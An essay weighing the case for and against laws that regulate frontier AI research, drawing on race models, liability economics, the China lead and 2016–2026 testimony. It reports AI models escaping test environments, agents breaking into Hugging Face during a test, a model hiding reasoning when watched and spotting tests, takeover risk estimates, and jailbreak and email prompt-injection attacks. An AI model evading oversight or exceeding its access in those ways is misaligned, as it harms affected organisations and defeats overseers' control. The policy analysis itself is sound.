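In *Statement of Greg Brockman*, OpenAI's chief technology officer asked for more money for basic research, more AI academics, and public contests to measure progress. To show why contests were useful, he cited the Defense Department's races for self-driving cars. In 2004 the best car managed seven miles of a 150-mile desert course. Three years later, six of the 11 teams completed a course through a simulated city. He also supported the council's plan for monitoring AI, and wanted officials to tell companies which kinds of progress they needed to know about. OpenAI's co-chairs, Elon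 Musk and Sam Altman, had each called for some regulation of AI in the previous two years, but Brockman did not ask for any in his written statement.

Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, was most worried about talent in his *Testimony Submitted to the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation* (2016). He estimated that a graduate with expert AI training added $5 million to $10 million to a company's bottom line. Universities therefore struggled to keep their professors. He suggested multiyear grants for the top 100 researchers, more fellowships for graduate students, and policies to keep attracting talented people from abroad. He also wanted a regulatory environment "that rewards innovation."

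In *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's main research laboratory, cited two studies of how many Americans died each year from preventable hospital errors. One estimated more than 250,000 and the other more than 400,000. He thought AI systems that caught such errors could save tens of thousands of patients a year. Senators who accepted these figures had a strong reason to worry about delaying AI in hospitals, but the figures had much less bearing on whether a laboratory should have to report a large training run.

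Brockman also told the senators that industry laboratories were "publishing everything they discover", though they kept product details private. The government could therefore follow AI research fairly easily without any power to demand information. The council had warned in October that competition might make the laboratories more secretive and progress harder to monitor. That has since happened, so an official who followed only published work would now miss much of what the leading companies do.

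## What is the case for legal limits on frontier research?

Two well-known people in the technology industry asked for regulation of AI before the White House began its study. One was Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. On October 24, 2014, he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat." According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he was increasingly inclined to think there should be some oversight, perhaps at the national and international level. He did not say what the overseers should do. CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* quotes him comparing AI developers to a man in a story who summons a demon and is sure he can control it.

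Musk gave a clearer reason on July 15, 2017, when he told a meeting of state governors that AI was a rare case where the government had to act in advance, because a reaction would come too late (Fortune, 2017). Three weeks later he sounded milder. *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017) described a request for study, which is much weaker than a limit on research.

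### Altman's five proposals

Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, was much more specific. In an early 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he asked every government to regulate the development of "superhuman machine intelligence" and made five proposals. The table compares them with the two measures that came closest to his subject in the following decade, the 2023 presidential order that President Trump later revoked and California's SB 53.

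| Altman's proposal (2015) | The 2023 order and SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Watch progress: look for groups that are training such a system, and have companies periodically show regulators what their systems can do | The order required reports on the training and testing of certain large models. SB 53 requires regular summaries of companies' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. |
| Require safeguards during development, such as computers with no outside connection, human approval for each round of self-improvement, and outside review of some code | SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased models and manage risks from internal use. The companies choose the safeguards. |
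| Require the first superhuman system to do no harm to humanity, detect any others, and otherwise have no effect on the world | Nothing similar |
| Fund research by groups that comply, especially on safety | Neither made research money depend on compliance. |
| Plan for how people will live alongside such systems | Nothing similar |

Lawmakers came closest to adopting Altman's first proposal, which asked companies to reveal what their systems could do but not how they worked. A government can ask for that without first solving any technical problem. Altman was not very optimistic about the safeguards in his second proposal, which he expected to help only with accidental errors, and he admitted that nobody knew how to build the rules in his third into a machine.

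Altman thought superhuman AI was probably decades away, much as the White House did a year later, but unlike the White House he favored regulation. He wanted a new agency because he thought the government had lost the technology industry's trust. He also noted that the government had classified privately developed knowledge before, as with SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers.

### Harm that a lawsuit cannot repair

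Liability normally gives a company a reason to be careful, because a company that expects to pay for accidents will spend money to prevent them. In 1984 Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out when this fails, in an article that had nothing to do with AI. A company will take too little care if it could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or if it expects to escape a lawsuit. Safety rules that apply in advance can then work better. For frontier AI the argument goes like this:

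1. Building a frontier model can endanger people who had no say in the decision.
2. Courts cannot repair the worst outcomes. Money does not bring back the dead, and no company could pay for a disaster that cost trillions of dollars.
3. A company that will never pay the full cost of a disaster will spend too little on preventing it.
4. The government should therefore require precautions before any harm occurs.

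Suppose a company worth $20 billion plans a training run with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the company can lose at most $20 billion, so its own expected loss is only $20 million. A $100 million precaution that halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $1 billion but the company's expected loss by only $10 million, so a company that cared only about money would not pay for it.

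In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin make a broader version of this argument. They describe an experiment with a language model that Meta had spent an estimated $5 million training to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers at MIT removed the safeguards for about $200, and the model then gave advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus. The professors acknowledge that getting such advice is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon. But the victims of an attack with such a weapon might never have dealt with Meta, and they would have trouble proving that Meta, as well as the attacker, was responsible. The professors conclude that the law should cover AI as a technology, beginning with research, as well as its individual uses.

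The best objection is that outsiders also share the benefits of research, which was the White House's reason in 2016 for wanting more of it. A rule that delays a new drug harms patients who had no say in the rule, so the argument shows that somebody should consider outsiders' interests but not that research should slow down. Arbel and colleagues favour precaution even though they accept that the benefits may be enormous and that nobody can be certain about either the benefits or the risks. Their position is easiest to defend for low-burden precautions against irreversible disasters, like the one in the example, and much harder to defend for a long halt to all frontier research.

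### A race that rewards cutting corners

Competition can push even careful developers to take risks. If the first company to build very powerful AI gains a great deal, and safety work takes time, each company has a reason to do less of that work than it would without rivals. A company that holds back alone may lose. On this argument, only a rule that binds all competitors can solve the problem.

*Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) illustrates this with a story about two scientists. Dr. Good tests her AI until she is confident it is safe, but Dr. Amoral skips the tests, so he wins any fair race. Alexander was criticizing the newly founded OpenAI's plan to publish its research, which would let Dr. Amoral download Dr. Good's discoveries and switch on the AI while she was still testing.

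Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already modeled the argument mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works well with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

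Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, 0.8 for the leader and 0.5 for the rival, with *e* = 0.5.

- If the leader takes every precaution, its score is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. The rival can beat that with a safety level of 0.69, which gives it a score of −0.19.
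- The rival would then have a 69% chance of success, worth 0.69 to it on average. If it let the leader win safely, it would get only 0.5. So it cuts corners, and the leader has to respond.
- The leader is secure once its safety level is down to 0.6, for a score of 0.2. To overtake it now, the rival would have to go below 0.3, which would be worth slightly less than 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the rival gives up.

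The leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Here it is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, so the leader wins with a 40% chance of causing a disaster, although it would have taken every precaution if it had been alone. If the gap were only 0.1, the chance would be 80%. With the original gap but an enmity of 1, it would be 70%.

More competitors generally increase the risk of disaster. If capabilities are spread at random between 0 and 1, every team knows all of them and *e* = 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Knowledge can also increase the risk. In otherwise the same conditions, two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, face a 50% chance, because neither can see that the other is close. This matters for reporting laws, because a company that has to publish its progress also informs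 its rivals, while one that reports confidentially to a regulator does not.

The model is highly simplified, with one race, one winner, and no small accidents that might warn everyone before a disaster. It assumes that precautions always slow a team down, but a commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, suggested that developers may need some kinds of safety for their systems to work at all. Armstrong and colleagues list other simplifications, such as the assumptions that all teams have the same level of enmity and know each other's precautions with certainty. The percentages therefore illustrate the incentives and are not forecasts.

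By 2026, advocates of legal limits could point to decisions companies had actually made. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Astra's testers then told OpenAI that they could not determine whether it was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez blames competition, since each week of delay gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework had allowed it to loosen its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

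The Financial Express opinion article *Who will put on the brakes first?* argues that safety is no longer a competitive disadvantage if every frontier developer has to follow the same rules. The race model doesn't include a government, but adding one to the two-team example supports this argument. Suppose the law requires both teams to keep a safety level of at least 0.75. The rival's best possible score is then 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so the leader can take every precaution, score −0.2 and still win. The chance of disaster falls from 40% to zero.

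But a US law may not bind every competitor. If only the leader has to obey it, the leader's best score is 0.8 − 0.75 = 0.05. The rival prefers to beat that score, and can do so with a safety level just under 0.45. The less careful team then wins, and the chance of disaster rises to about 55%, which is worse than with no law. Altman argued in 2015 that US companies had too large a lead for a little regulation to matter. In the model, though, a leader that far ahead would take every precaution without a law. The race argument therefore supports rules that cover all the leading developers, including foreign ones, much more strongly than it supports strict national rules. It gives little reason to oppose national rules that hardly slow anyone down.

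### Acting before anyone understands the technology

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, society can change it easily but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of an early British royal commission on motor cars, which thought the cars' most serious problem was the dust they raised from unpaved roads.

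Musk used half of this dilemma in 2017 when he said that people would not know how to react to AI until they saw robots "going down the street killing people", according to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*. This supports early regulation only if AI will be much harder for the government to control later and the government already knows enough to do something useful. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks the problem of later control is now urgent. In an October 2026 interview summarized in Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he estimated that governments might have only one or two years left to prepare, especially if AI helped to develop its own successors.

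The best reply to Musk is the other half of the dilemma, that a government that acts early may write the wrong rules. Altman's list shows how uneven such guesses can be. His idea of developing advanced systems on isolated computers looks sensible after the incidents of 2026, in which models got out of test environments and into other organizations' systems. But a statute based on his third proposal would have required a superhuman system to have almost no effect on the world, which would have made the system nearly useless.

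Rules can become hard to change too, as companies and officials build their routines around them. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can easily correct if they prove mistaken. This supports duties to report and test, with regular reviews, over detailed instructions about how to build a model. It also weakens the case for waiting, because a government that collects no information while it waits will not understand the technology any better afterwards.

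### The three problems of 2023

By 2023 the debate had moved on to large language models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that rules on particular uses, such as medicine or policing, would miss some of the most serious risks. Its 24 authors included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. One of them, Eric Horvitz, had emphasized the benefits of AI in hospitals at the 2016 Senate hearing. The paper named three problems.

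The "unexpected capabilities problem" is that developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. A model's average error on its training task falls smoothly as the model gets larger, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian, seemed to appear suddenly. Researchers disputed how sudden these jumps were. Even so, no one can test a general-purpose model on every possible task, and users kept finding new abilities after release. For example, they discovered that asking a model to reason step by step could make it much better at solving problems.

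The "deployment safety problem" is that safeguards on a released model can fail. Users had found wordings that bypassed models' restrictions. An attacker could also hide instructions in an email, and an AI assistant that read the email might follow them and send the attacker private data.

The "proliferation problem" is that other people can soon obtain or reproduce a dangerous model. Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week people had posted copies online. The next month, researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 to build an imitation of ChatGPT from LLaMA and another model's answers. Thieves could also steal a model before its release.

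Anderljung and colleagues wanted government to create a process for setting safety standards, give regulators a way to see what developers were doing, and enforce the standards. Enforcement might include licences to deploy frontier models and potentially to develop them. They thought existing models did not yet appear able to threaten public safety on a large scale, but that regulators should assume the next generation might be. They suggested a training run of 10^26 FLOP as a rough test for such models, which was perhaps more than anyone had used at the time. The same figure later appeared in US law.

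Their case for regulating development rested largely on what could happen after release. A developer may be unable to withdraw a model once it is released, so it should find dangerous abilities while it still controls the only copy. They acknowledged that open release lets academics study large models and makes the models cheaper for others to use, and they warned that overregulation could stifle innovation. A company could address most of their concerns by testing a model thoroughly and then keeping it private.

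### Dangers before any product exists

Keeping a model private does not prevent harm that it causes while its developer is training, testing or using it. Altman raised this possibility in 2015 when he wrote about an "accident" in which a superhuman system acts unpredictably. The argument is that a sufficiently capable model can affect the outside world before its release, but product rules apply only from release, so a law meant to prevent such harm has to apply earlier. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, made the first claim much harder to deny, because OpenAI agents carried it out while taking a cybersecurity test.

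Paul Christiano made the strongest current version of the argument in three lectures in Toronto from November 9 to 11, 2026. He helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, headed safety at the US government's AI testing office, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September. He was speaking only for himself.

Christiano's main concern is that companies will use AI to do AI research. If each model helps to build a better one, progress could become very fast inside a few companies, with little of it visible from outside. As evidence that models can do longer work, he cited a test of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). The share that AI systems did acceptably had risen from less than 2% to around 40% in a year. He also said that AI had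 advanced mathematics more in October than in the previous decade. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he expects something similar in machine learning because he thinks the field is a lot like mathematics, though messier and more dependent on scarce computing power.

In the same lecture he put the chance that research would keep accelerating at about two thirds, up from one half, but warned that the data behind this estimate were poor. The companies hold most of the relevant information. He said that three researchers from the evaluation group METR had spent weeks reviewing private data at Anthropic and reached a similar conclusion, but could not publish the results. This is a good argument for requiring companies to report on their internal research, even if Christiano is wrong about the danger, because the reports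 would help to show that.

Christiano expects that people will find much of this research extremely hard to follow and will therefore need AI systems to check other AI systems. In an October interview with BetaKit, *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he conceded that the incidents so far had caused only very small harms. He worries about the same behaviour in far more powerful systems.

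A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that a regulator would do better than the companies. In Rodriguez's account, Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. A government inspector deciding whether to approve Astra would have had the same trouble judging it as the outside testers did. This is a serious objection to a licence that depends on passing a safety test. An inspector could still refuse permission when the results are unclear, but would then block some safe models too. The objection is much weaker against rules on security, incident reports or the isolation of test computers, because an inspector can check compliance with those without knowing what a model would do.

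### What advocates were asking for by late 2026

In October 2025 Hinton and many other researchers and public figures signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. In the October 2026 interview Hinton focused on a more limited rule. He said that AI development would not stop, and that companies should have to prove a frontier model safe to independent reviewers before release, as drug makers do with a new medicine.

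Hinton introduced Christiano's lectures in November and said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he compared human supervision to asking a five-year-old to supervise an extremely tough adult. Christiano said in the first lecture that the risk of an AI takeover in the next three years was high, according to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and that no person or government could stop them. He thought the chance would be roughly 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hoped more caution would make the odds much better, but still thought the risk was exceptionally high under realistic policies.

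These numbers are weak evidence by themselves. Christiano said he had no quantitative model and any figure was a subjective opinion. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, the former chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed a 10% estimate from Hinton as "not grounded on science". Huang is right that nobody can calculate such a figure reliably. But many precautions would be justified even if the true risk were far lower, such as the 1 in 1,000 chance in the example above. The size of the risk matters much more for a proposal to slow the whole industry.

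Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, while they and governments build the security and oversight they would need to stop later. He also wants more transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination. Some company leaders have taken similar positions. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch and could lead to a coordinated slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. In September, Musk and Altman endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, according to Hanania's *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*

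These proposals would restrict research to very different degrees. Under Hinton's approval rule, a company could not sell a model until it had shown the model was safe, but it could still use that model to design the next one. Hassabis's 30-day rule would allow the same if the company never launched the model. Christiano's slowdown would apply to development itself, so it would cover both cases, but it would also do the most harm if he has overestimated the danger.

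## What is the case against regulating research itself?

Most opponents of rules on AI research would still let the government regulate products that use AI, such as diagnostic programs and driverless cars, but not the laboratories that trained the models in them. Several of their objections are strong against a ban or a licensing requirement but much weaker against a duty to report.

### Regulating uses instead

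In September 2016, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published a report by a panel of 17 experts. The panel thought it would be "misguided" to regulate AI in general, because AI had no clear definition and its risks differed greatly between fields. AI100's *AI Policy, Now and in the Future (Annotated)* (2021), a later edition of one chapter, describes the existing American approach of leaving each sector to its own agency. Programmers often build software from general-purpose components, and the panel considered it neither feasible nor desirable to hold everyone who writes a component to the standards of its most dangerous use.

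Oren Etzioni, a member of the panel who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, became a prominent advocate of this approach. He wrote in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 opinion article for the *New York Times*, that the government should regulate the "tangible impact" of AI systems and not try to rein in the field. In *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, he proposed five rules for applications. They would ban AI weapons, make people legally responsible for what their systems do, require bots to identify themselves, protect confidential data, and stop AI from increasing existing bias. He wanted existing agencies to enforce such rules and proposed none for research.

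In *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2017), Etzioni and his father, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, emphasized the benefits that would be lost by holding research back. AI was already helping to detect cancer and prevent aircraft collisions. In one test, a robot stitched a cut intestine better than human surgeons did, and needed no help in 60% of the trials. The Etzionis thought the danger of letting such work continue was too speculative to justify slowing it, partly because machines "have no goals or motivations of their own." *Eyes on AI*, a reply published in the same magazine, agreed that fears about human extinction did not justify regulating all development, but argued that someone still had to monitor scientific discovery. The Etzionis' reassurance looks much weaker since the break-in at Hugging Face.

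In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more developed case for regulating uses, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. They expect AI to spread gradually too, however fast the models improve, so they think its benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. They also expect companies to try a system on minor jobs before major ones, so that a system that takes instructions too literally will fail early.

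Their argument about misuse does not depend on slow adoption. A criminal who wants to steal an employee's password may ask a model for a persuasive email, and the model cannot tell whether the email is for fraud or marketing. If it refuses every such request, it also blocks honest marketers. Email filters, browser protections and staff training work no matter which model wrote the message. For biological weapons, they favor restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment.

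The economic part of this argument has held up so far. In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that US growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. The security part has held up less well. They had argued that tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders, who can search their own systems first. But *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, describes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes before users received them, so the fixes helped the attacker. Still, a US limit on research would not have stopped this, because anyone can download GLM-5.3. Getting the fixes to users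 faster would have helped, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures of that kind.

Their case is weakest when a developer uses its own models internally. Nobody had promoted the agents in the Hugging Face break-in from minor jobs to major ones. A company can also give an unreleased model important research work without any customer or regulator checking the model first. Congress could regulate this as one more "use", but no existing agency is responsible for it as the FDA is for medical devices. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a response on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual early effects do not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

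Narayanan and Kapoor also reject calculations like the earlier one about a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, then settled the question with more measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable past events or precise model for an AI catastrophe, so they consider any percentage a personal judgment. They add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious objection to a ban, but an unknown risk is not necessarily small. As with the asteroid, gathering more evidence can reduce the uncertainty. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who generally prefer regulating use, make an exception for transparency.

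In a 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest judging any intervention by whether it acts on anticipated harm without evidence that the harm has occurred, whether it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and whether it bypasses normal lawmaking. The more often the answer is yes, the stronger the justification has to be. They ask supporters of strict controls where they would stop, for instance whether the government should have to approve every new model or limit where AI researchers can move. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that their own alternative, resilience, needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and that the federal government has been poor at providing these. Their approach would do little to protect a country that neither restricts research nor pays for better defences.

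### Rules that outlive their assumptions

Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, made the best-known case for permissionless innovation in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*. He argued that if governments base policy on worst cases, they will also prevent the best ones, which nobody can list in advance. In his view, people who want to restrict a technology should therefore have to show that it does serious harm, and courts and existing laws can deal with most problems as they appear. His main example was the internet. In 1997 the Clinton administration advised governments to avoid undue restrictions on online commerce, and Hagemann recommended the same approach for AI in 2016.

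Early rules can also write a mistaken view of the technology into law. Suppose that in 2016 Congress had required a licence for programs that improve by competing against themselves. That would have seemed sensible after AlphaGo, which trained partly by playing Go against copies of itself. The law would have covered a harmless board game program and missed the first large language models, which learned by predicting text.

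Narayanan and Kapoor give examples closer to current law. A legislature might classify all AI in insurance as "high-risk", even though some programs decide claims and others only read scanned forms. A law that only distinguishes fully automated decisions from all others gives companies no reason to develop better ways of supervising a system without having a person approve each decision.

The internet is a less comforting precedent than Thierer suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that regulators responded slowly to social media, and researchers still dispute how much harm its recommendation algorithms did. Waiting for proof works best when harm is visible, easy to trace and reversible. The reporting duties that Collingridge's advice supports are also less likely to become obsolete, since a duty to report serious accidents does not depend on how the models work.

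### What studies of regulation have found

Economists have measured how rules affect innovation in other industries. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, examines French labour law, which becomes much stricter when a company reaches 50 employees. The company must then create, for example, a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll. The share of companies that innovated fell sharply just below 50 employees.

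Companies of different sizes may differ in other ways, so the three economists ran a second test. They examined how companies responded when demand grew in their export markets for reasons outside their control. Companies usually innovated more, but those just under 50 employees responded much less, apparently because they did not want to grow past that threshold. Using a model fitted to the data, Aghion and colleagues estimated that the rules acted like a 2.6% tax on profit and reduced innovation across the economy by about 5.7%, which would lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. They estimated that the loss to the public was equivalent to at least 2.2% of consumption.

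Aghion and colleagues found that regulation reduced patents for minor improvements but not for radical inventions. They suggest that a company about to cross the regulatory threshold wants an invention big enough to justify the extra burden. Research on other labour rules is mixed. They cite work on US states that found more innovation after states strengthened employees' protection against dismissal.

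The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union privacy law that began to apply in May 2018, seems to have had a much larger effect on mobile apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. More than a third of the available apps left the store when the law took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*. Because it is hard to predict which apps people will like, a rule that discourages half of all attempts also prevents many of the successful ones.

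Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose about 32% of the benefit they got from apps, not counting the value of better privacy. Apps did become less intrusive, though part of that change had begun earlier. The law covered any company that handled EU residents' personal data, wherever it was based, so the economists had trouble finding unaffected apps for comparison, which makes their exact figures less certain than the French study's.

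These results carry over only partly to frontier AI. Many app developers were small, and some gave up because compliance cost more than an app was worth. A company that spends $20 billion a year will not abandon its next model over a report that costs $20 million, or 0.1% of its budget. It might keep a training run just under 10^26 FLOP to avoid a legal duty, as some French companies stay at 49 employees, but a more capable model is usually worth far more than the saving. The GDPR study is a stronger argument against rules that would cover startups and university groups, where many small attempts produce a few unexpected successes.

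Regulation can also discourage innovation at large companies, however. Most of the total loss in the French estimate came from less innovation at companies that had already grown past a certain size. A rule that delays every new model by months could also discourage a large developer far more than paperwork would. Researchers can't measure this effect with the same statistical methods because there are too few frontier developers to compare.

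The form of a rule also matters. AI100's *Guidelines for the Future* cites a study by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan of privacy rules in the United States and four European countries. Detailed rules in France and Spain encouraged a "compliance mentality", in which companies focused on avoiding fines. Broader goals in Germany and the United States, combined with strict transparency and real enforcement, did more for both privacy and innovation. Five countries are a small sample, but the result supports broad goals over detailed rules.

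Some rules can help a new industry. Narayanan and Kapoor credit the 2016 federal rule on small drones with ending legal uncertainty. The numbers of registered drones and certified pilots then rose rapidly, though cheaper drones may explain some of that growth. In *The Dual Imperative*, Carvão (2024) argues that innovation versus regulation is a false choice, because containing catastrophic risks will require new inventions and companies need a reason to work on them.

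### Rules that protect the largest firms

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a problem now known as regulatory capture. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in June 2023, arguing that some executives who asked for regulation wanted a cartel that would protect them from startups and free software. A few weeks earlier, Altman had proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license the most capable models. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, made the same charge in 2026 against the plan proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

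If a licence costs $10 million in tests and lawyers, that is 0.1% of a $10 billion budget but 20% of a $50 million one. Large companies can afford it, but some of their future rivals will never start. Narayanan and Kapoor add that concentration can be dangerous in itself. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in one dominant AI model could similarly affect every product built on it. If only a few companies can develop the best models, only their employees will have the access that some safety research requires.

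But frontier AI became concentrated without a licensing law. Carvão blames the cost of computing power, the need for enormous amounts of data and the small number of top researchers. Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023. Large technology companies have also often fought regulation. AI100 reported in 2016 that Google, Facebook and Amazon had lobbied the government not to designate them as critical infrastructure, because they expected the designation to lead to rules that would slow their product development. A company's support for a law is therefore weak evidence that the law would protect it from competitors.

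Whether regulation favours established companies depends on which companies it burdens. A licence that every newcomer needs before training a model favours established companies. A law whose heaviest duties apply only to the largest developers, as in California's SB 53, mostly has the opposite effect. The large companies could still capture the regulator by supplying most of its expertise. AI100 warned that officials without enough training might take the industry's word and approve a system nobody had properly checked, so a government that wants to regulate frontier developers needs its own experts.

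### The lead over China

Etzioni warned that AI research would continue everywhere and that the United States would suffer economically and militarily if it fell behind. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes Sacks as later saying that the country was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so that every month counted. Amodei favours a slowdown but accepts part of the argument. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Amodei wrote that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects would overtake them.

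Estimates of the lead in 2026 depend on what the testers measured:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading US models. Its method resembles the scoring of a school exam. Each model has an ability and each task a difficulty, and the gap between the two determines the model's chance of success. DeepSeek's own choice of tests made the lag look like two months, while CAISI (2026) chose its tests in advance and included some that were not public.
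- Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.
- Epoch AI also compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones. The open models were four months behind overall in May, and six to seven months behind on hacking in October.
- The UK's AI Security Institute had put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

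Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, shows how much the choice of test matters. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) described it as practically equal to Anthropic's most advanced model, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse than the newest leading models at hacking. In late November, Ahmed wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that the overall gap could grow to nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and US efforts to prevent copying.

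A US rule on research would give China the lead only if it slowed American companies by more than these gaps. A reporting duty would barely slow them. A 30-day review before release would delay every model by a month, but companies could work on the next one during the review, so a seven-month lead would shrink to six and stay there. Delays add up if a company has to stop work. Suppose a company needs six months to build each model, and a law makes it wait two months before starting each one. Its fourth model would arrive after 32 months instead of 24, and the seven-month lead would be gone if Chinese companies kept up their old pace.

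Chinese companies would also have to keep up that pace on their own. 80,000 Hours argues that they could not stay close without American help, since the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power and Chinese companies rely on American chips. Some may also train their models on the answers of American ones, a method called distillation. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's models. To the extent that Chinese developers copy American models, slower progress in the United States would slow them too.

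A rule's effect on the US lead depends as much on its content as on the delay it causes. A law requiring companies to protect their models against theft and distillation could widen the lead, while one requiring them to publish their training methods could narrow it. Congress could also let the president suspend a limit if Chinese developers came too close.

Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. She warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI. This is a good reply to Sacks, because any lead can always look too small. It is less of a problem for Amodei's version, which allows the United States to slow down only as far as its lead permits. The China argument is therefore strong against a long halt by the United States alone, but weak against duties that would delay research by a few weeks.

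Many customers choose between American and Chinese models on price. El Financiero described a test in which seven models built the same online coffee shop. The job cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. The San Francisco startup Polsia cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model. A research rule would affect such choices mainly if it raised American prices, which were already much higher without one.

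### Research as speech

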